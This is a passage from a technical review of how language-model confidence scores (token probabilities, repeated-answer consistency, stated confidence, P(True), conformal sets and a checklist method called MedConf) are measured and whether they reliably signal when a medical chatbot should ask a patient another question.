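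The replies probably shouldn't be split equally among the diseases, since flu is a more common cause of fever than pneumonia. But consistency can still overstate accuracy when flu is only the most likely cause. Suppose 40% of patients who report only this complaint have flu, and no other disease accounts for more than 20%. A model that names the most likely disease each time will say "flu" in all ten replies, so its consistency is 100% but its accuracy is 40%. Each reply is a reasonable best guess, but repeating it doesn't show how likely it is to be right.

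Consistency measures how far one answer dominates the model's other answers to the same input, so it catches errors that vary from one reply to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) claim only that their method detects *confabulations*, which are arbitrary wrong answers and only some of the false statements that models produce. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method won't catch a model that makes the same mistake consistently. This limitation matters in a consultation because the model has the least information at the patient's first message, and is therefore most likely to answer with a common disease every time.

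### Verbalised confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model for a confidence score. Ren and colleagues' basic prompt gives the model the case and the model's proposed answer, and requests a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be true. A reply of 85 becomes a confidence of 0.85. One variant asks for an explanation before the score, and another asks for five guesses at the score. Rating scales like MediQ's work the same way, but the designer has to convert the words into numbers. The fourth of five ratings becomes 80% if the designer divides by five, or 75% if the lowest rating counts as zero.

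A model's stated confidence score is text that it generates, and nothing in the procedure ties the score to how often such answers are right. Bentegeac and colleagues had nine models state a score next to each exam answer. The models gave scores above 80, in multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. If a model did the same in a consultation, its score would almost never be low enough to trigger a question at three of the four thresholds that Li and colleagues list (60%, 70% and 80%).

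Asking a model how likely a disease is, rather than how confident it is in its answer, doesn't guarantee an accurate number either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared estimates from a model and from clinicians with reference ranges. In a case of possible pneumonia, the model's median estimate before any test was 72%, while the reference range was 25–42%. The clinicians' median was even further off, at 80%. A model that learns from what people write may well learn their overestimates.

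*P(True)* is a cross between asking the model and reading its token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to option A. If it puts 0.7 on A after proposing trazodone, P(True) is 0.7. Ren and colleagues define it differently. They repeat the true-or-false question $K$ times and count:

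$$C = \frac{\text{number of replies that say "True"}}{K}$$

Seven "True" replies out of ten also give 0.7, but ten repeats can produce only eleven different scores, so many patients will tie.

P(True) avoids the problem with "anticholinergic toxicity" because it measures confidence in the whole diagnosis from a single token, however long the name. It helps less with the patient with a fever. A model that always answers "flu" may also judge "flu" to be true, since the same training shaped both replies. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models may be overconfident about their own answers, or that those answers may be close to the boundary between what the model accepts and rejects. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also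 helped, particularly when answers were short.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate its confidence before drafting an answer. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, graded the answers, and trained it to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. This confidence score rose when they added a document containing relevant facts. A score used to decide when to ask a patient another question should likewise rise when the patient supplies a missing symptom. The score was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task, so a medical version would probably need training on graded answers from real or simulated consultations.

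### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of a score. The designer chooses a rate, such as 90%, and the method builds sets that should contain the right answer at least that often. A set of five diagnoses indicates much more uncertainty than a set of one.

Testoni and Calixto describe a version for multiple-choice questions. It starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one 20 times, and the question's score is 1 minus the share of replies that were right. In their example, 17 of 20 replies correctly say that the pancreas produces insulin, which gives a score of 0.15. The designer sorts the scores and finds the value $\hat q$ that 90% of them do not exceed, which is 0.65 in the example. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times, and the set includes every option whose score is at most $\hat q$:

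$$\text{set} = \{\,a : 1 - \text{share}(a) \leq \hat q\,\}$$

With $\hat q = 0.65$, an option needs at least 35% of the replies to enter the set. Suppose the model is given the woman's first message and, in 20 replies, chooses trazodone 11 times, paroxetine 8 times and zolpidem once. Their scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, and diazepam, which the model never chose, scores 1. The set contains trazodone and paroxetine, so a trigger that allows an answer only when one option remains would lead to another question.

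However, set size can mislead when the model is most uncertain. If the replies split evenly, with five for each drug, every option would score 0.75 and the rule would produce an empty set. A designer who uses set size to decide when to ask another question has to treat an empty set as a reason to ask.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{right answer is in the set}) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer accepts, here 0.1. (For it to hold exactly with $n$ calibration cases, $\hat q$ must be the score ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom. With 320 cases, that is the 289th.) It doesn't require the model to be accurate or its shares to be calibrated. A poor model just gets larger sets.

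Conformal prediction requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new case in with the calibration cases must not change their joint probability. Random draws from one population meet this condition. It fails if the model is calibrated on exam questions and used on real patients, or calibrated on complete histories and used on first messages. A clinic would have to calibrate on its own kind of patient, with histories as incomplete as those the model will be given.

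Even then, the 90% is an average over all patients, and it may not hold for those the model stops questioning. Suppose that after the third question, the sets for 90 of 100 patients contain the right diagnosis. Forty patients have a set with only one diagnosis, so the model diagnoses them and keeps questioning the other 60. If all ten misses are among those 40, the model is right for 30 of them, or 75%. This selection happens again at each turn if the model checks after every reply and stops the first time the set is small enough. The simple guarantee covers a decision made at a fixed point for everybody, but not the group of patients for whom the model stops.

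Coverage can fall short on exam questions too. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage and calibrated on 320 questions per specialty, but one general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 85.5%. They interpreted the shortfall as overconfidence and a failure of the calibration to carry over to the test questions. For about one test question in twenty, none of the model's 20 replies was right. An answer that never appears scores 1, so any threshold below 1 excludes it. The same problem arises with the fever patient. If the model says "flu" 20 times, pneumonia can't enter the set unless the threshold is high enough to admit every answer. Without a fixed list of options, the method couldn't include pneumonia as a candidate at all.

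### Access and cost at each turn

Some of these methods work with any chatbot, while others need data that only some providers reveal. Bentegeac and colleagues could get token probabilities for OpenAI's models but had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces did not supply them at the time of the 2024 study. The table shows how many times the main model has to run for each ask-or-answer decision, including to draft the diagnosis.

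| Method | Access needed | Runs per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Share of the most frequent answer | Text only | One per reply, for example 10 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text only if the designer counts replies | 10 in Testoni and Calixto's tests |
| Stated score or rating | Text only | 1 if the score comes with the answer, 2 if a second prompt asks for it |
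| P(True), from the probability of "true" | Token probabilities | 2 |
| P(True), from repeated replies | Text only | 1 plus the number of repeats |
| Conformal set | Text only, plus calibration cases with known answers | 20 in Testoni and Calixto's tests |

A consultation with ten decisions takes ten model runs with a token-level score, 100 with semantic entropy and 200 with a conformal set. The runs for one decision can happen at the same time, so the patient need not wait ten or twenty times as long, but each run still costs money. Semantic entropy for free text also requires comparing the replies in pairs, up to 45 pairs for ten replies. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this takes little computation compared with writing the replies, because the comparing model is much smaller and fewer than 20 replies are often enough.

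Testoni and Calixto also tried to get a confidence score from a single run without token probabilities. They used models that write out their reasoning, and counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it. A simple regression, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turned the three counts into a score. The method adds almost no computation per turn, but it needs marked cases and a model whose reasoning the designer can see.

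## Whether medical confidence scores match accuracy

Using a model's confidence to decide when to ask another question works only if that confidence tracks the model's chance of being right. Researchers have mostly tested this on exam questions, because they know the answers and each question contains every fact the examiner thought necessary. If a score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on exam questions, it is unlikely to do better when a patient has reported only three symptoms.

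### Confidence that models state

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 655 licensing exam questions in five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965, although the three versions of a question are not independent tests. For each question, the model chose an answer and gave the four options confidence scores that added up to 100%.

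Average confidence across the 12 models was 76.1% when the answer was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. The table gives percentages for six of the models, ordered by how much more confident they were when right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
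| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 76.4 |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-7B were overconfident by about 30 points, while GPT-4o was underconfident by 11. Calibration therefore varied a lot between models, but all of them were poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap in confidence between the two, at 5.9 points, although Omar's team report GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points as the widest. GPT-4o's scores typically varied by about 15 points around their average. If they followed a bell curve, a gap of 5.4 points would give an AUROC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

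Omar and colleagues emphasise that the more accurate models tended to be less confident in their right answers (correlation −0.40). That result compares models, so it helps someone choosing one. A trigger for asking another question relies on one model's confidence, so that model must be less confident when its answer is wrong.

Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about 2,500 MedQA questions in mid-2024 and had it rate only the answer it chose. Its confidence was consistently above 80, compared with an average of 63% when it had to divide 100% among four options. The questions also differed, but the prompt probably explains much of the change. A designer who rewords the prompt will therefore probably need to choose a new confidence threshold.

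Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o had the highest AUROC for stated confidence, at 0.70, and the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini, had the lowest, at 0.51. GPT-3.5 also scored near chance, which makes its confidence a poor trigger for further questions. At its best threshold, 98%, it would have answered without asking another question in 95% of the cases it got right and 91% of those it got wrong.

### The probability of the chosen letter

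For the same nine models, the probability of the token for the chosen letter was a much better score than stated confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues found that it separated correct from incorrect answers better in every model. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a trigger used this probability with the best threshold for each model.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Wrong answers that trigger a question | Right answers that trigger a question |
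|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 87% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 83% | 29% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 63% | 34% |

For GPT-4o, this would be a useful trigger for asking another question. Using its stated confidence instead would have flagged 74% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the same questions were used to set the thresholds and to test them.

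The best thresholds were also very high. GPT-4o's was 100% after rounding, and no model's was below 91%. Letter probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well, but they are poorly calibrated and bunch up near 100%. A designer who took them at face value and set the threshold at 80% would let many wrong answers through.

Brier scores confirm this once they have something to be compared with. A model that is right a fraction $a$ of the time and states exactly $a$ for every answer has a Brier score of

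$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a),$$

which is never more than 0.25. Bentegeac and colleagues report scores from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b with letter probabilities, and from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini with stated confidence. Gemma 2-9b's 0.35 is worse than any such constant score, even though its letter probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so saying "89%" to everything would have given it 0.098, about the same as its stated confidence achieved. Its good Brier score comes almost entirely from its accuracy.

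The probability of the answer letter is of limited use in a consultation, which has no lettered options. Testoni and Calixto had models write out an answer and scored confidence over the whole text, although the questions still had four options. Token-level scores did much worse than they had on a single letter, probably because most tokens in a written answer have little to do with which option the model chose.

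### Repeated answers across specialties

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy, which measures how far the meanings of repeated answers vary, was the best score overall. They give exact figures for two models that write out their reasoning, on the six more common specialties:

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B: AUROC | ECE | s1.1-32B: AUROC | ECE |
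|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

The score based on features of the reasoning had the lowest calibration error, partly because the researchers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong. But it ranked DeepSeek-R1-70B's answers worse than semantic entropy did.

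More accurate models did not always have more useful confidence scores. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten, had the best AUROC at the standard temperature setting, despite getting about half the questions wrong. At a higher temperature, DeepSeek-R1-70B overtook it, but the small model's AUROC of 0.868 was still close to Llama-3.1-70B's 0.873, even though their accuracies were 42% and 78%. When the small model can't answer a question, it probably gives a different answer each time, which makes the error easy to detect. A stronger model may repeat the same wrong answer, which would be harder to detect.

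Bentegeac and colleagues found that more accurate models were also better at discrimination, meaning that their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. If this held generally, confidence scores should become more useful as newer models become more accurate, but semantic entropy shows no such clear trend. Testoni and Calixto separately tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was more accurate than most of the open models but often discriminated less well. Its AUROC was 0.75 in gastroenterology, 0.90 in cardiology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science.

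Some of those differences between specialties are noise. GPT-4.1 reached 0.95 in clinical psychology, but it got 94% of the 106 questions right, so the figure depends on six or seven wrong answers. Speech and language pathology is a clearer warning. GPT-4.1 answered 31% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUROC was 0.50. The score therefore gave no help where the model most needed it. (The published calibration figure for that specialty, 0.016, is the average of ECE and the Brier score. It is too low to be believable, because a model with that accuracy and no discrimination should have a Brier score above 0.2.)

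### Models from 2025

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of the 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of undergraduate medical questions. After each answer, the researchers used a second prompt to have the model rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

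| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

An error of six points is a clear improvement on the small models of 2024, some of which were off by 20 to 40 points in tests by Bentegeac and colleagues. The more accurate models still weren't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated, because it was overconfident.

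These results say little about whether a trigger would work, because Boie and colleagues did not report discrimination. Suppose a model had Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy and gave every answer a confidence of 89%. Accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so this model's calibration error would average about 0.04. That is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's actual figure, yet the score would be useless for deciding which patient to question. (Claude's own 0.060 is probably too high, since dividing 100 questions into bins adds noise to the error.)

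An ECE of 0.10 does not necessarily mean confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, although they equate the two. A model that is right every time but always reports 90% confidence has the same ECE and gives no wrong advice.

Differences between specialties were larger than most differences between models. Averaged over the six models, the error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for how hard the questions were, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, a clinic that used a single confidence threshold would unknowingly accept different risks for different complaints.

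Stronger models have since replaced all six. The gross overconfidence of GPT-3.5 and the small 2024 models is probably a poor guide to the best current ones, and a low ECE for GPT-5 may not carry over to its successors. The evidence of improvement is mainly about calibration, so it doesn't settle whether newer models have become better at giving their wrong answers lower scores than their right ones.

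### Severe errors with high ratings

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, studied questions closer to what patients ask. They generated ten questions about each of 200 radiology reports, such as where in the body a finding is. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered all 2,000 questions twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. The three models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers on a three-point scale, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the grades.

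The correlation between confidence and grade was at most 0.124. The ratings hardly varied: GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9, and Grok rated 69% of its answers 10. Of GPT-4o mini's answers rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers. The detailed results list 146 severe errors (131 in the abstract), and 129 of the 146 had a rating of 8 or higher.

Shin and colleagues call this a calibration deficit, but a correlation can't measure calibration, because adding two points to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. Correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination. It also tends to be low when most answers are good and most ratings are the same, and mistakes by the grading model may have lowered it further.

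Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave low confidence ratings, but severe errors were more common among the answers that received them. The published rates imply that it rated only about 140 of its 4,000 answers below 8, yet these included 10 of its 26 severe errors. Holding back every answer rated below 8 would have caught those 10 while withholding few other answers, but the remaining 16 severe errors would have reached the patient.

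### Confidence when most of the history is missing

All these tests measured confidence after the model had received all the information it would get, but a score used to decide whether to ask another question has to work before that point. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model diagnosed appendicitis. Its confidence was 76% based on average token probability, 67% based on the share of repeated answers that agreed (10 of 15), and 60% based on the score the model stated. In a related example, the patient adds that they have watery diarrhoea and that their wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch. This points to gastroenteritis, an infection of the gut.

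To test confidence on partial histories, Ren and colleagues used three sets of cases:

- 171 from DDXPlus, a synthetic collection that they had GPT-4.1 turn into dialogues;
- 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD;
- 181 from MedQA, with the answer options removed.

The researchers kept only longer cases and made six versions of each. The shortest, labelled 1%, had a single exchange or sentence, and the others had 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the record. For each version, the model wrote a diagnosis and the researchers scored its confidence. They tried all 27 methods on Llama 3.1, and the 11 that need only text on GPT-4.1.

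Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more of the record. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy, at 0.989 on DDXPlus, 0.981 on MediTOD and 0.989 on MedQA. These correlations alone do not show that confidence is a good guide to when to stop asking.

The AUROC figures are much less impressive. The table shows the best existing method of each type and the correlation for the best verbalised score. It leaves out MedConf, the method Ren's team propose.

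| Cases and model | Token-level AUROC | Consistency-level AUROC | Verbalised AUROC | Verbalised correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, Llama 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.870 |
| MediTOD, Llama 3.1 | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.895 |
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.935 |
| DDXPlus, GPT-4.1 | not tested | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.989 |
| MediTOD, GPT-4.1 | not tested | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.981 |
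| MedQA, GPT-4.1 | not tested | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.987 |

On MedQA, GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning before stating a confidence score. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.987, but the AUROC was only 0.642. This means that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about 36% of the time, counting ties as half.

With an AUROC that low, a system that used confidence to decide when to ask another question would either miss many errors or question many patients unnecessarily. If scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to catch 80% of wrong diagnoses would also mean questioning about 63% of the patients whose diagnosis was already right. With an AUROC of 0.87, which GPT-4o's letter probabilities reached on complete questions, that share would be about 23%.

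### Why the correlation is so high

The two measures differ because the correlation uses averages. Ren and colleagues don't state how many points go into each one, but their rank correlations suggest six, one for each level of information. The rank correlation of six points without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{6(6^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k d_k^2}{35},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks at level $k$. The sum is always an even number, so the only possible values near the top are 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and so on. Nearly all the published rank correlations are values that this formula can produce.

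Averaging removes the differences between patients that a trigger depends on, and it can remove them completely. In an invented example with 100 patients, the model gives every patient the same confidence at each level.

| Share of the record | 1% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses out of 100 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Confidence for every patient | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

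The correlation between accuracy and average confidence is 1, but at any one level, confidence can't distinguish patients with correct diagnoses from those with wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. With a threshold of 65%, the model would ask all 100 patients the same number of questions and stop when half the diagnoses were wrong.

The confidence in the example is also badly calibrated. It is 30 points too high at the start and five points too high at the end, but the correlation is still perfect. Ren and colleagues don't report calibration error, so we can't tell from their results whether 80% confidence on a partial history means an 80% chance of being right.

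Even their AUROC figures may be too high. The paper doesn't say whether they were calculated for each level separately or for all six together. Pooling the levels in the invented example gives an AUROC of 0.70, because right answers are more likely to come from later levels, where confidence is higher. So if the published figures are pooled, GPT-4.1's 0.642 could largely reflect the general rise in confidence. A better test would compare patients at the same level and check whether confidence rises more for patients whose diagnosis has changed from wrong to right.

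To help decide when to ask another question, a confidence score must at least rise on average as the patient supplies more facts, and several methods showed no reliable rise. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For GPT-4.1, the correlation for the share of the most frequent answer was 0.834 on MedQA but only 0.356 on MediTOD and 0.105 on DDXPlus. When GPT-4.1 gave five guesses at its confidence instead of one, the correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.59.

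None of the 228 published correlations is negative, which is surprising when so many are weak. They may be absolute values. If so, a moderately high correlation could come from a confidence score that fell as accuracy rose.

### Scores that depend on the cases and the wording

No existing method worked well on all three sets of cases. With Llama 3.1, the average uncertainty over each next token had an AUROC of 0.766 on the exam cases in MedQA but 0.501, no better than chance, on the synthetic dialogues in DDXPlus. A designer who tested it only on exam cases would think it was the best score available.

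The cases in this benchmark differ from ordinary exam questions in two ways, since the model has only part of the record and must write a diagnosis without answer options. Either difference could lower the AUROC, so it is hard to say how much of the poor discrimination comes from missing information. An experiment that kept the options and removed only the facts would separate the two effects. The models also received the record in its original order and did not choose which facts to see. A model that asks questions would gather different facts, depending on how good its questions were.

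Ren and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when the patient adds nothing new. They took one or two exchanges from a DDXPlus dialogue, had GPT-4.1 reword them, and appended the result to the input. Across three versions of this test for the same patient, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's confidence averaged 15% of the mean for average token probability, 24% for the share of the most frequent answer and 48% for stated confidence.

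Scores of 30, 60 and 90 for one patient would produce a variation of roughly 48%. Stated confidence had the strongest and most consistent correlations with accuracy in the benchmark, but it was the least stable of these three scores when the facts stayed the same. Patients often repeat themselves in different words, and with a score this unstable, the repetition alone could push it over the threshold and end the questioning.

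## Being right and having enough information

Asking the patient another question whenever a model's confidence is low makes sense only if the patient can supply what is missing. Comparing confidence with correctness doesn't test whether the patient can. Confidence can be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient, and an answer can be right even when the model had far too little information.

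### Three reasons for low confidence

Suppose three patients have stomach pain, and the model has 60% confidence in its diagnosis for each of them.

| Why the model is unsure | What the patient has said | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Patient facts are missing | They have pain, nausea and a slight fever, but nobody has asked about diarrhoea | A question to the patient |
| The model lacks medical knowledge | They have named all their medicines, but the model doesn't know that one of them can inflame the pancreas | A guideline or a specialist |
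| The case stays uncertain | They have answered every useful question, and two diagnoses still fit | An examination, a blood test or a scan |

If the AI asked another question whenever its confidence was below 70%, it would ask all three patients, but only the one with missing facts has anything useful to add. The patient with the medicines resembles a case in *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where the diagnosis depends on a link between a class of HIV drugs and acute pancreatitis.

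*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) also separates missing patient facts from missing medical knowledge. Its example is the question "What should I take for a headache?" A model that has learned every guideline on painkillers may still be unable to answer safely, because the choice depends on facts no textbook contains, such as whether the person asking is pregnant, has liver disease or takes a blood thinner.

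A single score can't distinguish the three patients because it averages over everything they might say next. If the model's probabilities are consistent, its confidence $c$ before a reply $r$ is

$$c = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer is right} \mid r).$$

Suppose the model suspects appendicitis and is considering asking about diarrhoea. It estimates a 40% chance of a "yes", which would lower its confidence to 15%, and a 60% chance of a "no", which would raise it to 90%. Its current confidence is therefore $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.60$, or 60%. But its confidence could also be 60% if neither answer would change it. The confidence score alone therefore doesn't show whether the question would nearly settle the diagnosis or make no difference.

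Checking whether the model repeats itself doesn't solve the problem. Abbasian's team hid symptoms from two synthetic cases and had five models diagnose each case 500 times. One patient had a viral throat infection, and several versions of the test produced "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, which was consistently wrong. The other had heart disease caused by poor blood flow, and GPT-5.5 gave five different diagnoses. Both cases lacked patient facts, but only one of them produced visible doubt. (Two cases can show that this happens, though not how often.)

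### A correct guess from two symptoms

Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports stomach pain and fever, and a model that correctly diagnoses food poisoning. Appendicitis or a urinary tract infection could cause the same symptoms. The diagnosis therefore deserves much less confidence as a conclusion from the evidence than it would if confidence only meant being right. Ren and colleagues argue that a medical confidence score should cover both whether the diagnosis is correct and whether there is enough information to support it, and that existing methods can't assess whether the input is complete.

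Even a perfectly calibrated model can stop asking questions too early. Suppose that of every 100 patients who report the same two symptoms to a clinic, 90 have food poisoning, six have a urinary tract infection and four have appendicitis. A model that diagnoses food poisoning with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated for these patients. But if it stops asking questions once its confidence reaches 80%, it would end all 100 consultations after the first message, including those of the four patients with appendicitis.

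The model could easily avoid some errors, even though a threshold of 80% allows up to 20 in 100. Questions about diarrhoea, pain when urinating and the exact location of the stomach pain would probably identify several of the ten patients with other conditions. But ruling out every alternative would be impractical, even for a cold. How much information is enough depends on how serious the alternatives are and how hard it is to check for them.

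### Removing the key fact

If low confidence means that patient facts are missing, removing an important fact should make a model less sure. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with MedAbstain, which contains 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact in each question that was most needed to answer it correctly, then rewrote the question without it. The researchers gave models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families each question with and without that fact, and with and without an extra option to abstain. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested.

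Machcha and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by the size of its conformal prediction sets, where a larger set means more uncertainty. Removing the key fact enlarged the sets only slightly. Adding the option to abstain enlarged them much more, and doing both enlarged them the most. The researchers conclude that the option to abstain matters more than the missing information. But a set could also grow just because there is one more option to include, even if the model's uncertainty about the medical question stayed the same.

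For the typical model, accuracy hardly changed when the key fact was missing and there was no option to abstain. The remaining details and the answer options were probably often enough for a good guess, and models may also have seen some of the public MedQA questions in training. If a model is correct about as often without the fact, a well-calibrated confidence score should stay about the same. A confidence trigger would then give no reason to ask for the fact, however well calibrated the score.

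Human annotators checked whether these gaps mattered clinically, using 50 questions and answers from Qwen models. They rated the missing facts from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential), with a median of 3 and an average of 2.4. For 49 questions, they also judged whether a clinician would hold back from answering, and they said yes for 38. The model abstained on only five of those 38 (13%).

It also abstained on two of the 11 questions that a clinician could have answered, so five of its seven abstentions were appropriate, a precision of 71%. A model that picked seven questions at random would also have been right about five times, because abstaining was appropriate for 78% of the questions. Machcha and colleagues interpret the 71% as a sign that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The numbers are small, but there is no evidence in them that the model could tell when information was missing.

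Asking models to reason step by step made little difference, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in reasoning switched on. The basic prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it said that exactly one option was correct and told the model to make its best effort to choose it. Abstaining also only meant declining to answer, so a model that would have asked the patient for the missing fact had no way to do so.

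### Comparing the patient with a list of symptoms

MedConf, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, tries to measure information sufficiency directly:

1. The model drafts a diagnosis from what the patient has said.
2. A keyword search retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical papers, reference works, textbooks and Wikipedia.
3. The model turns the passages into a list of expected findings and rates the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak.
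4. It marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said.
5. It uses the marked list to give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Ren and colleagues show the list for the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, whom the model diagnosed with appendicitis. I added the last column below.

| Expected finding | Importance | Status | Could the patient supply it? |
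|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the lower right abdomen | Strong | Missing | Yes |
| Nausea and vomiting after the pain begins | Strong | Supported | Yes |
| Tenderness on examination | Strong | Missing | No |
| Fever | Moderate | Supported | Yes |
| High white blood cell count | Moderate | Missing | No |
| Ultrasound or CT scan | Moderate | Missing | No |
| Earlier stomach or bowel problems | Weak | Missing | Yes |
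| Result from a clinical scoring system | Weak | Missing | No |

With MedConf, the model gave a score of 30 for this message. The other three methods that Ren and colleagues tried on it gave scores between 60 and 76, so at a threshold of 50, only MedConf would have led to another question.

But the list mixes facts that nobody has asked for with facts that the patient can't provide. MedConf has no fixed formula for the score, so suppose that strong, moderate and weak findings count for three, two and one points. The supported findings are worth 5 of the 17 points, or 29%. Confirming where the pain is and the earlier problems would raise the total to 9 points, or 53%. With a 60% threshold, the model would keep asking the patient questions when an examination and a blood test were needed.

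The language model also makes every judgement in this process, and it can be wrong. In the example, it marked "nausea and vomiting after the pain begins" as supported, although the patient had mentioned only nausea and had not said when it started.

A more serious objection is that the list depends on the model's first diagnosis. If the model suspects appendicitis but the patient has gastroenteritis, the useful clues are diarrhoea and relatives who are also ill. Neither is on the list for appendicitis, so the list gives the model no reason to ask about them. The model drafts a new diagnosis at each turn, so it can recover if the patient happens to mention the diarrhoea. But MedConf never makes a list for a competing disease, so a wrong diagnosis can score highly if the patient has most of its expected symptoms.

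### How well the checklist predicts right answers

Ren and colleagues tested MedConf on the same partial histories they used to compare 27 existing methods. The table shows MedConf's AUROC beside the best result from those methods.

| Cases and model | MedConf | Best existing method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, Llama 3.1 | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.052 |
| MediTOD, Llama 3.1 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.051 |
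| MedQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.030 |
| DDXPlus, GPT-4.1 | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.113 |
| MediTOD, GPT-4.1 | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.044 |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.023 |

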